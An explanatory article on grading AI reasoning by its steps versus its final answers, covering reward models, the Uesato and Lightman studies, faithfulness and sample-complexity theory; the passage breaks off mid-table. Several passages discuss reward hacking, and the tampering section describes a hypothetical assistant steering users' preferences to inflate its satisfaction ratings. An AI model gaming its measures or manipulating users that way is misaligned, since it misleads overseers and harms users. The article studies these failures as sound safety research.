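# Grading the reasoning or grading the answer: process and outcome measures in evaluations of AI

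## Grading the steps and grading the answer

An evaluation of how well an AI system reasons can grade the final answer, the steps that led to it, or both. Language models usually write out their working on hard problems before they answer, and this working is called the *reasoning trace*, or trace. An *answer grade*, also called outcome evaluation, depends only on the final result. A *step grade*, usually called process evaluation, depends on whether the written steps are correct. The *grader* is the person, program, proof checker or other model that assigns the score; many papers call it a "verifier". The difference between the two grades matters because evaluators want to know whether they can rely on a system for problems that nobody has tried it on yet, and the grades can support different conclusions.

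Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print a solution that one of their language models wrote to a grade-school arithmetic problem. The task is to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. In the first line, the model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. In the next, it writes that the man goes out "6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct answer.

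The final answer, twelve, matches the key and gets full marks when only the answer is graded. When the steps are graded, the first line passes but the second fails, so the trace fails. Both equations are true, and the error is entirely in the words around them. Uesato and colleagues call the example "lemon-picked", so it shows what can happen but not how often. They had fine-tuned this model by rewarding only correct final answers, so a false sentence was not penalized as long as the number was right.

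Answers can be right or wrong and steps can be sound or flawed, which gives four cases.

| | Steps sound | Steps flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Both grades pass it | Answer grade passes it, step grade fails it |
| **Answer wrong** | Answer grade fails it, step grade passes it | Both grades fail it |

The face-mask trace is a *flawed but correct solution*, which an answer grade overrates. Uesato and colleagues measure how common such solutions are with a trace error rate, the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one incorrect step. If a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly and has a trace error rate of 10%, 8 of the 80 correct answers have a flawed trace. The researchers report this rate separately from the error rate on answers because checking the answers can filter out bad traces that end in a wrong answer, but not those that end in the right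 one.

A step grade overrates work that has sound steps but a wrong answer, at least for someone who needs the result. Such work is rare in mathematics, since valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. When sound mathematical work is marked wrong, it is usually because the answer key has a mistake, the question is ambiguous, or a program that matches text rejects "1/2" because the key has "0.5". In those cases the answer grade is wrong. Sound steps lead to wrong answers more often in laboratory science, where a careful chemist with a contaminated sample can do everything properly and still name the wrong compound.

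When the answer is wrong and the steps are flawed, the two grades agree, but grading the steps can also identify the *first error*, the earliest step that is wrong.

### How a model learns to grade

People cannot read every trace that a large training run produces, so developers train reward models to do the grading. These come in two kinds. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was right. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step and usually learns from labels on steps. Uesato and colleagues built both kinds to give a score after every line of a solution. The ORM's score estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, while the PRM's estimates the chance that everything so far is correct.

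To label traces for the PRM, people marked the first line with a major mistake, meaning a line that contained incorrect information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every line before it counts as correct, and that line and all later ones count as incorrect. Under that rule, the first line of the face-mask trace is labelled "correct" and the rest are labelled "incorrect", including the line that gives the right answer. An ORM would learn from the same trace with every line labelled "correct".

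Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also stopped labelling at the first error. This limited the extra work for labellers, who without an answer key would have to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution was correct. It also made the comparison fairer, because labels on later errors would have given the PRM an even larger information advantage over the ORM. The rule suits short, tidy solutions better than the output of newer models that correct themselves as they go. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, includes a trace in which the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and returns to the original equation. Labelling every step from the first error onward as incorrect does not distinguish an error the model later repairs from one that ruins the solution.

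Someone who wants to compare whole solutions needs one number for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities together:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the PRM's probability that step i is correct. One doubtful step sinks the product, as it should, but length lowers it too. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and forty such steps give 0.45.

The standard use of such a score is *best-of-N*, in which a model samples N solutions to a problem and the grader keeps the one it scores highest. Lightman and colleagues judge a reward model by how often the solution it keeps has the correct final answer. So they test a grader of steps by grading answers. They acknowledge that automatic checking misgrades solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning, and a PRM that rejected the face-mask trace in favour of a clean one would score no higher on this measure.

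### What counts as a step

In work on reward models, a step is usually a line of text and the outcome is a short answer. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, which a program can grade by matching characters.

The outcome of a mathematical proof is whether the argument establishes the theorem, and its steps are the individual inferences. There is no final number to match, so a grader has to check the inferences to judge the outcome. Human experts do this, and models increasingly do too. If the author writes a *formal proof* in a language such as Lean, a program checks every inference, and the answer grade and the step grade are the same.

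"Process" and "outcome" have their broadest meanings in evaluations of scientific agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools: it runs a simulation or an instrument, takes in the result and chooses its next action. The outcome is success at the task, such as identifying the ions in a solution. To grade the process, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, had a language model label each step by its role in the inquiry: forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, justifying a conclusion, updating a belief or committing to a hypothesis. The same model then linked steps that depend on each other. Under this scheme, a flawless step can still count against the agent, as when it runs a measurement perfectly but doesn't use the result, which Ríos-García and colleagues call evidence non-uptake.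 Checking each line for false statements would miss this failure because it lies in the connection between steps.

### Three questions that often get confused

Discussions of AI reasoning tend to conflate three things: whether the answer is right, whether the written trace is a valid argument for it, and whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The third property is called *faithfulness*. In the face-mask problem, the answer is right but the argument is invalid. Nobody can tell from reading the trace whether it is faithful. Some part of the network may have handled the two days correctly even though the written steps were wrong, or the model may have multiplied the numbers in the question because that often works.

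A step grade measures whether a model's written reasoning is valid, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. People who argue for grading steps sometimes write as if it measured both. Uesato and colleagues note that most of a model's reasoning happens in the network's activations, and that the written trace need not represent it. For example, a model could recall an answer from its training data and then write a valid but unfaithful derivation of it.

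A reasoning trace's validity and its causal importance to the answer need separate tests. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests validity by giving a second model the question and the trace and having it predict the answer. If the trace supports its answer, the second model should reach the same one. As the paper's title indicates, rewarding right answers guarantees neither property.

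How much faithfulness matters depends on what the evaluator wants. An evaluator who needs one theorem proved can check the proof and ignore where it came from. But predicting how the system will do on the next problem requires knowing about the system itself, and a valid trace helps with that only if the process that produced it will operate again. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell makes the case for caring about faithfulness in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), saying that people want "the right answer for the right reason" because that lets them trust a system.

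### Trust on unfamiliar problems

Ríos-García and colleagues make the same claim about science. They argue that task scores do not predict behaviour on new problems, and that the process behind a result determines whether people can trust the system outside the conditions in which it was tested. Testing this empirical claim requires a measurable definition of trust. A problem is *off-distribution* if it differs from the training or test problems in difficulty, length, subject or form. Trust on such problems can be defined in at least three ways.

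The simplest measure is accuracy on new problems. Uesato and colleagues took models trained on GSM8K and tested them on pre-algebra questions from a different dataset. Lightman and colleagues used more than 200 questions from mathematics competitions and recent American school examinations in calculus, chemistry and physics, all released after the base model's training data was compiled. A milder test keeps the task the same but changes the conditions around it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reword the instructions, reorder the fields in a database or make a tool fail, then divide the agent's accuracy with the change by its accuracy without it.

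Evaluations can also measure how consistent an agent is over repeated attempts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. A common statistic, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ríos-García and colleagues also report Pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that solves a given problem 80% of the time, with independent attempts, pass@5 is above 99.9% and Pass^5 is 33%. Pass@k suits a user who can check every attempt and keep a good one, while Pass^k is more useful to someone who has to accept whatever the agent produces. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, but one that always fails scores 1, the maximum, so the score is hard to interpret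 without the agent's accuracy. The same researchers also compare the actions an agent takes from run to run, which measures process but not whether the actions were correct.

Finally, a system can earn trust by abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. Uesato and colleagues let a model decline a fixed share of the problems, those whose chosen solutions got the lowest reward-model scores, and counted errors on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues instead collect a confidence figure for each task and measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether, for example, tasks at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how often a success has higher confidence than a failure. An agent that is right on 60% of tasks and reports 60% confidence for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

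These can come apart, and a grade that predicts one of them may be no help with another.

### From 2022 to the present

The argument for grading steps took its current form in 2022, when Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, called on the field to supervise process. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those in which people understand and supervise each step to those trained as a whole for their final results. They credited most of the ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, and preferred the process end for two reasons. First, some important work, such as long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, yields no outcomes in time to learn from. Second, a sufficiently capable system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to game it, raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure. They pointed out that engineers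 expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, without having watched many such telescopes unfold. Systems trained end to end had already displaced more structured ones in vision and language, though, and Ought described the general question of which approach would win as "up in the air".

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that training on steps and training on final answers gave similar rates of wrong answers but different rates of wrong steps. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that a process reward model (PRM) picked out correct solutions to harder problems better than an outcome reward model (ORM) did. Labeling steps was expensive. The first team had 1,560 human-annotated solutions after cleaning, and the second collected 800,000 step labels. An answer key costs almost nothing by comparison, and it can grade as many attempts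 as a developer can afford to generate.

Published methods for training reasoning models have since mostly graded the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, which was rewarded for giving the correct final answer and for using the right format, with its reasoning between a pair of tags. The reward therefore depended on whether the reasoning was present, but not on its content. The developers chose this partly because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model. They also did not use learned reward models, whether process or outcome, on reasoning tasks, because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs.

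Later reports describe similar methods. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a rule-based outcome reward for reasoning and agent tasks, with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. *GLM-5* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, describes "binary outcome rewards" for mathematics, science, code and tool use. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) restricts reinforcement learning to prompts whose answers a program can check, so that noise from a learned grader cannot overwhelm the training signal. The leading American laboratories keep much of their training secret, so these reports do not show whether those laboratories use the same methods.

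Answer rewards have not replaced every other kind of reward. An experimental variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 borrowed a separate reward method for mathematical proofs. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has the model itself grade outputs against written rubrics. Researchers also keep looking for step rewards that need no human labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method that derives them from outcome labels alone. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trains on outcomes only for 50 updates, then adds step rewards from fixed rules to the outcome reward. Its rule for mathematics checks whether the numerical equalities in a trace hold, a check the face-mask trace would pass.

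## When the two grades carry the same information

If flawed reasoning never led to a right answer, an evaluator who checked only answers could also tell which reasoning traces were sound. How far a real test falls short of this depends on how often the model reasons soundly and how often unsound reasoning still reaches the right answer.

### Inferring sound reasoning from a right answer

Suppose that a share s of a model's solutions is sound, meaning that every step is correct. Assume that sound solutions are always right and that unsound ones are right with probability g. Then s of all solutions are sound and right, and (1 − s)g are unsound but right, so

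P(sound | right) = s / (s + (1 − s)g)

If 60% of the solutions are sound and g is 0.05, this comes to 0.6 / 0.62, or about 0.97. An evaluator who trusts the reasoning behind every right answer will be wrong about 3 times in 100. If only 20% are sound and g is 0.2, it is 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.56, and the same evaluator will be wrong 44 times in 100. A right answer multiplies the odds that the reasoning is sound by 1/g, which is 20 when g is 0.05 and 5 when g is 0.2.

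Harder problems lower s almost by definition. g depends partly on the form of the question. A blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time with four options and almost never when the answer is a five-digit number. But a model can also reach the right answer by remembering it, by making two errors that cancel, or by working out a few small cases and extrapolating to a formula it cannot justify. To be 95% sure of the reasoning behind a right answer when s is 0.2, an evaluator needs g to be below about 0.013. When s is 0.05, the limit is about 0.003. So the answers on a test of hard problems need to be much harder to reach by bad reasoning than those on a test of easy problems, and only people who read the traces can find out whether they are.

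Uesato and colleagues think g is unusually low in mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. They were surprised that their outcome reward model (ORM) agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps but with the answer-based labels it was trained on for 77%, and they offer the low g as one possible reason. They suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold in other subjects.

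Information theory can measure how much the two grades overlap. With s = 0.6 and g = 0.05, learning whether the answer is right removes about 87% of the uncertainty about whether the solution is sound. When both are 0.2, it removes about half.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, use similar reasoning to ask when a grader trained only on answers must learn something about steps. Their grader is a language model that reads a solution, thinks in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Only that last prediction earns a reward. They prove that the grader's written thoughts contain at least this much information about which steps are correct:

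uncertainty about the outcome before thinking − uncertainty due to the grader's errors about the outcome − uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the correctness of every step were known

The last term grows when unsound solutions often succeed. The guarantee also disappears if the grader can tell without checking the steps that a solution will fail. Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee is small. The bound cannot exceed one bit, because whether an answer is right is at most one bit of information, while identifying the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits.

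In practice the grader often learned more than the bound requires. Training one small model on 3,200 solutions with answer labels raised its score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, from 60.3 to 85.2. On a similar test with records of AI agents, its accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a looser link between steps and outcomes, because an agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which leaves no wrong step to find. A different model kept improving at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse, which suggests that it had found a shortcut.

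### How much harder it is to learn from outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare how much data a learner needs under each kind of supervision. They treat a task as a sequence of H decisions, each with a reward. With process supervision, the learner sees the reward for every decision, and with outcome supervision it sees only the total. In both cases it learns from a fixed set of traces produced by a single policy, which is a rule for making the decisions.

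Their method turns the second kind of data into the first. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can now run on the completed data. For any new policy, the error in its estimated performance is at most proportional to

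H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of traces, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often that action appears there in the data.

C applies to single steps, and this is the important part of the theorem. Suppose a task has ten choices between left and right, the data come from coin flips, and the new policy always goes left. If the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices, C is 2. But only one trace in 1,024 goes left every time, so an analysis that compares whole traces would have to use a ratio of 1,024. Jia and colleagues show that learning from outcomes needs only a polynomial factor in H more data than learning from steps, where researchers had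 expected an exponential factor.

Totals can determine the step rewards, even though errors can cancel within a single trace, as when a function overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates a later one by the same amount. The proof relies on many traces passing through the same situation with different beginnings and endings. If the errors in the beginnings varied much, they could not cancel against every ending, and some of the totals would be wrong.

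The theorem therefore needs several assumptions. The total must be the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function must be among the candidates, and the data must cover whatever the policies under consideration might do. (A refined version needs coverage only of the best policy.) The current situation must also contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A language model meets this last condition because its situation is the entire text so far, but this means that two traces that differ in their first word never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole traces. In the left-right example, C rises from 2 to 1,024. A learner with step rewards faces the same ratio, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantee is of little use to either learner.

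The result also covers only data collected in advance. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to learners that gather their own data, and find that the two kinds of supervision are still nearly equivalent when a related measure of coverage is bounded. Without that bound, a learner that sees only total rewards can need far more attempts than one that sees the reward for each step. In a family of two-step problems that Chen and colleagues construct, with rewards that depend on d features, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with only totals.

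A polynomial factor can also mean many more examples. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that outcome supervision needs about n / ln n times as many labelled examples as process supervision, where n is now the number of steps and no step is redundant. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows for such factors. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of models, the number of examples needed by learners that see full chains of steps does not grow with the length of the chain.

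None of these results lets an evaluator infer from a right answer that the steps were sound. In the theorem of Jia and colleagues, a flaw counts only if it lowers the total. The face-mask trace earns full marks despite a false sentence in its second line. A reward function that gives 1 to the last line and 0 to the others fits that total perfectly, and a policy that always wrote such traces would be optimal. The total would reflect the false sentence only if somebody marked that sentence down, which is step grading. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states that a learner that sees only outcomes can test whether a step was valid only through the step's effect on the distribution of outcomes. If a false sentence and a true one lead to right answers equally often, an evaluator can't tell them apart from answer grades, however many there are.

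### Two meanings of a step score

People often call any model that scores steps a process reward model (PRM). But if the model scores each step by estimating the chance of eventual success, as an outcome reward model (ORM) does, each score is a prediction of the answer's grade.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove that training on outcome labels produces scores that estimate a partial solution's chance of ending in a right answer, which reinforcement learning researchers call its value. Suppose that ten sampled solutions share their first two lines and seven of them end in the right answer. Those lines then have the label 1 seven times and 0 three times, and the score that minimises the squared error is the average, 0.7. With enough samples, the score of any partial solution approaches its true value.

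A value can differ sharply from a correctness score, as in the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 6, 4, 1 and 1, a player who starts with 6 − 4 = 2 has calculated correctly but can't make 24 from the remaining 2, 1 and 1. The step would be marked correct, but a good value model would score it near zero. Yu and colleagues used a value model to choose among partial solutions and solved 78.7% of these puzzles, compared with 11% when the same generator wrote its most likely solution. When searching for a solution, it can therefore be more useful to predict success than to check for errors.

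A common way to avoid paying for human labels is to sample many continuations from each step and score the step by how many reach the right answer. This score can mislead when used to judge reasoning because, as Fan and colleagues point out, a step that can lead to a right answer need not be correct. The score also depends on the solver that writes the continuations, and bad steps will score well if a strong solver repairs its mistakes.

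Jia and colleagues also examine which of these forecasts can safely serve as rewards in training. One candidate is the Q-function, the chance of success after each step. Another is the advantage function, which measures how much the step changes that chance. If a step raises a solver's chance of success from 40% to 70%, its advantage is 0.3. They prove that a policy that maximises the total advantage also maximises the original reward, whichever solver supplies the forecasts, but a policy that maximises the total Q-function can be far from the best.

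For example, suppose route A leads to the right answer 60% of the time regardless of the next step. On route B, one next step guarantees success and the other guarantees failure. The solver that supplies the forecasts always takes A, and would choose the failing step if it were on B.

| | Sum of success chances | Sum of advantages | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 60% |
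| **Route B, then the good step** | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 100% |

Adding up the chances of success counts the same chance twice on route A, so the worse route gets the higher total. The changes in the chance of success do add up to the real difference between the policies.

Jia and colleagues describe the advantage function as an optimal process reward model, and it is optimal for reaching good outcomes. But it does not measure whether a step is sound. The false second line of the face-mask trace would have a positive advantage if it made the model more likely to answer 12.

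### Turning step scores into one score

A grader can combine step scores by multiplying them or by taking the lowest, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two solutions. Suppose one solution has ten steps scored 0.95 each and another has three steps scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70. The short solution ranks higher if the scores are multiplied (0.69 to 0.60), but the long one ranks higher if the grader takes the lowest score (0.95 to 0.70).

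The product is the right rule if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. Ten small risks then add up to a large one. The minimum leaves out this accumulation because it uses only the lowest step score. It makes more sense when the doubts have a common source, such as one ambiguous phrase in the question that affects every line, because the steps then share a single risk.

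Some graders need neither rule because their last score already covers the whole solution. The PRM of Uesato and colleagues, for example, estimates after each line the probability that every line so far is correct. If it scores three lines 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, the estimate for the solution is 0.86. Multiplying the three scores would give 0.74, which is too low because it counts the chance of an early error more than once.

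Lightman and colleagues used the product and the minimum of the same scores to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. Choosing by the product gave a right answer to 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the minimum gave one to 77.6%. Their labellers had also marked some steps as neutral, for example when a step was valid but a poor idea. Counting those steps as errors reversed the order, with 77.4% for the product and 77.8% for the minimum. The choice between product and minimum hardly mattered in this test, where all the solutions came from one model. It could matter more when comparing a terse model with a long-winded one.

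### Tampering, and the price of preventing it

An AI system that acts in the world may be able to change how people measure its success, which safety researchers call tampering. A system that solves mathematics problems cannot do this, because it cannot change the answer key. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction, which could raise their reported satisfaction by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

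In such a case, bad conduct may succeed more often than good conduct, which would make a high score evidence of bad conduct. Suppose 60% of an assistant's conversations are honest and the rest are manipulative. If honest conversations earn the top rating 70% of the time and manipulative ones earn it 90% of the time, only about 54% of top-rated conversations are honest.

The argument for step grades is that they remove the reward for tampering. If a person judges each action on its merits when the system proposes it, a later change in the user's preferences cannot raise the reward for that action. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the system might still take actions that change people's preferences, but that effect would not lead training to favour those actions. The alternative is to keep the outcome measure and penalise tampering when somebody notices it, but unnoticed tampering would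 go unpenalised. It is hard even to say how anyone would establish that an assistant had shifted its users' preferences.

The protection depends on how the grader judges. A person who approves a step because similar steps have turned out well is indirectly grading outcomes. If the person cannot follow the step, they can judge only whether it looks good, and training will then reward steps that look good. The strict condition in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) is that people must understand each component's role and have arguments that it will fulfil that role, or must delegate this to something they understand in the same way.

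This condition also underlies the main objection to grading steps, which is that the system can then use only methods people already understand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing computer chip layouts, where grading the outcome takes only figures such as power consumption and chip area, but grading the process takes detailed expertise. Ought's example of outcome training is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or built-in rules. Ought concedes that training a whole system on a single metric will almost always improve that metric, and expects developers to face strong pressure to train this way even where it makes the system's parts harder to understand. Uesato and colleagues accept that, to compete in general, step grading will have to extend human understanding. They suggest giving graders better training and tools, or help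 from other AI systems, for instance by having two models debate a question in front of a human judge.

The objection is weaker where a grader can check a step without being able to invent it. A proof checker can verify every inference in a proof whose strategy no mathematician would have thought of, so grading the steps does not limit the prover to familiar ideas. Go has no comparable standard, because the rules determine only which moves are legal, and a legal move is good only if it helps to win. Rewarding a program for moves that experts approve of would do little to encourage moves they do not yet understand.

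## Experiments that trained models on step grades and on answer grades

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of step grades and answer grades on problems written in ordinary language. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters in two ways on about 7,100 GSM8K problems. To train it on answers, they showed it five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and fine-tuned it on the solutions that ended in the right number. They ran this cycle five times and used the best resulting model. To train it on steps, they fine-tuned it to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. This required people to write a full solution to each problem, while answer training required only the final number.

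At test time each model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions whose final answer was right.

| Model trained on | Solution picked by | Wrong answers | Flawed traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
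| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

An evaluator who checked only answers would have rated the first two models as nearly equal, although one produced flawed traces almost twice as often. (The face-mask solution came from the answer-trained model.)

The trace figures are noisy. Two raters read each of 200 solutions per model, and the table averages their verdicts. Counting only flaws that both raters saw gives 7.9% for answer training and 4.8% for imitation under majority voting. Counting flaws that either rater saw gives 31.7% and 18.0%. Answer training does worse on both counts. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34. Raters who looked for the first error in the training data reached a kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues explain that a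 wrong answer usually comes from one clear mistake, whereas flaws in solutions with right answers are subtler. They also print five randomly chosen "flawed" solutions and disagree with the rater about one of them, which the rater failed because of a blank line. In another, about a leaking boat, the last line of working gives 1.6 litres of water, but the final answer is 16, which is correct.

The ORM improved the traces as well as the answers, which fits the earlier finding that its scores matched human step labels better than the answer labels it was trained on. When the ORM replaced majority voting as the way to choose among the imitation model's solutions, the share of right answers with flawed traces fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. A grader that checked only the final answer could not have done that. Uesato and colleagues also trained a model on the solutions that the ORM scored highest, instead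 of on every solution with a right answer. With an ORM choosing the solutions in both cases, this model's share of flawed traces was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the answer-trained model. A reward model trained only on answers therefore provided most of the benefit of step grading.

The small gap between the ORM and the PRM is harder to interpret because the PRM was an ORM with some extra training on steps. Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 labelled solutions, so they started the PRM from the ORM's weights.

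Uesato and colleagues also let models decline the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores. The imitation model's error on the rest fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM, while the answer-trained model's error fell only threefold. Sounder traces may help a reward model identify answers that are likely to be wrong, though the researchers say this needs more investigation.

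The kind of training made no visible difference on unfamiliar problems. The team tried six versions of the system on 633 pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems, and all of them got between 63% and 68% wrong. The PRM version did worst, at 67.7%. Nobody graded the steps on these questions, so it is unknown whether the sounder reasoning carried over.

### Harder problems and many more labels

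Lightman and colleagues asked the narrower question of which labels produce the better grader. They used a version of GPT-4 to write solutions to MATH problems and never trained it on the reward models' scores, so only the reward models differed.

Their labellers could see the right final answer but no worked solution. To avoid paying for labels on obvious mistakes, the team mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM scored highly, and retrained the PRM as labels came in. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, so the training data contained many errors that spoil an answer and few flawed solutions that still reached the right one.

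On 500 held-out problems, the ORM picked right answers slightly more often than a majority vote did. The PRM did much better than either, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices, unlike the PRM's, got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM rated too highly.

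These two reward models had learned from different solutions, however, and the ORM's labels counted every flawed but correct solution as good. Either fact could explain the gap. Removing both confounds with human labellers would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM as a stand-in for people and trained much smaller reward models on its judgements. They took one set of solutions and labelled it in three ways:

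- the large PRM marked each step up to the first error;
- the large PRM gave one verdict on the whole solution, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- a program checked the final answer.

Step labels produced the best grader at every size of training set, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Labels from the large PRM's overall verdicts came second, and labels from answer checking came last. The gap between the last two shows the harm done by rewarding solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The large PRM supplied both the step labels and the overall verdicts, so the gap between the first two shows the value of knowing where a solution goes wrong. Lightman and colleagues explain this second gap by noting that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, and a label that marks the whole solution wrong leaves the reward model to infer which step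 was at fault.

The same experiment helps reconcile the two studies. With few step labels and many answer labels, the graders performed about equally well, and Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, compared with 800,000 for Lightman and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues also used a stronger model and harder problems, but their small models also showed the benefit, so it does not require a very large model.

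Their test on newer exams used 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics competitions | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues' text gives the total number of questions as 224, but the rows add up to 234, and only 234 reproduces the PRM's overall score. The ORM beat a simple vote only on the competition questions, which most resemble its training problems. In the three school subjects, the ORM did worse than voting, while the PRM did better. The samples are small (the PRM's 18-point lead over the ORM in calculus amounts to eight questions), and Lightman and colleagues call the shift from the training problems modest. Still, the results are direct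 evidence that step labels can produce a grader that generalizes better to new material.

Although a PRM learns to judge steps, both teams compared their reward models mainly on final answers, partly because of cost. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 problems, or 930,000 solutions. A program can mark that many against an answer key, but people cannot realistically read them. Uesato and colleagues did pay people to read traces, but only 200 per model. An answer key is also a stricter test of the PRM. Human step labels would have favoured the PRM, which was trained on such labels, but it did better even on final answers, which the ORM was trained to predict. The larger study cannot show whether the solutions the PRM picked had sounder steps.

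### Step labels without people

To avoid paying people to label steps, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled each step automatically from eight sampled continuations, called *rollouts*. A "soft" label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. A "hard" label is 1 if any rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

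The *Math-Shepherd* team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained their PRMs on the hard labels. When choosing among 256 solutions, the PRM beat an ORM for all three models tested. For one based on Llama 2, accuracy on MATH was 44.5% with the PRM and 40.4% with the ORM. On the easier GSM8K, it was 93.2% and 91.8%. The team also used the PRM to give a reward after every step in reinforcement learning. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when the reward came from the ORM.

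Rollouts cost less than human graders but still take a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a later method, OmegaPRM, reduces this computation with binary search. OmegaPRM tests the middle step first. If some rollouts from there still succeed, it searches for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16.

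The step labels were the bigger problem. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models to build a PRM from rollouts. The team compared PRMs trained on step labels from three sources. It tested each PRM on picking the best of eight solutions and on finding the first error in the solutions of ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first error with the share of sound solutions that it passed, and is low if either share is low.

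| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
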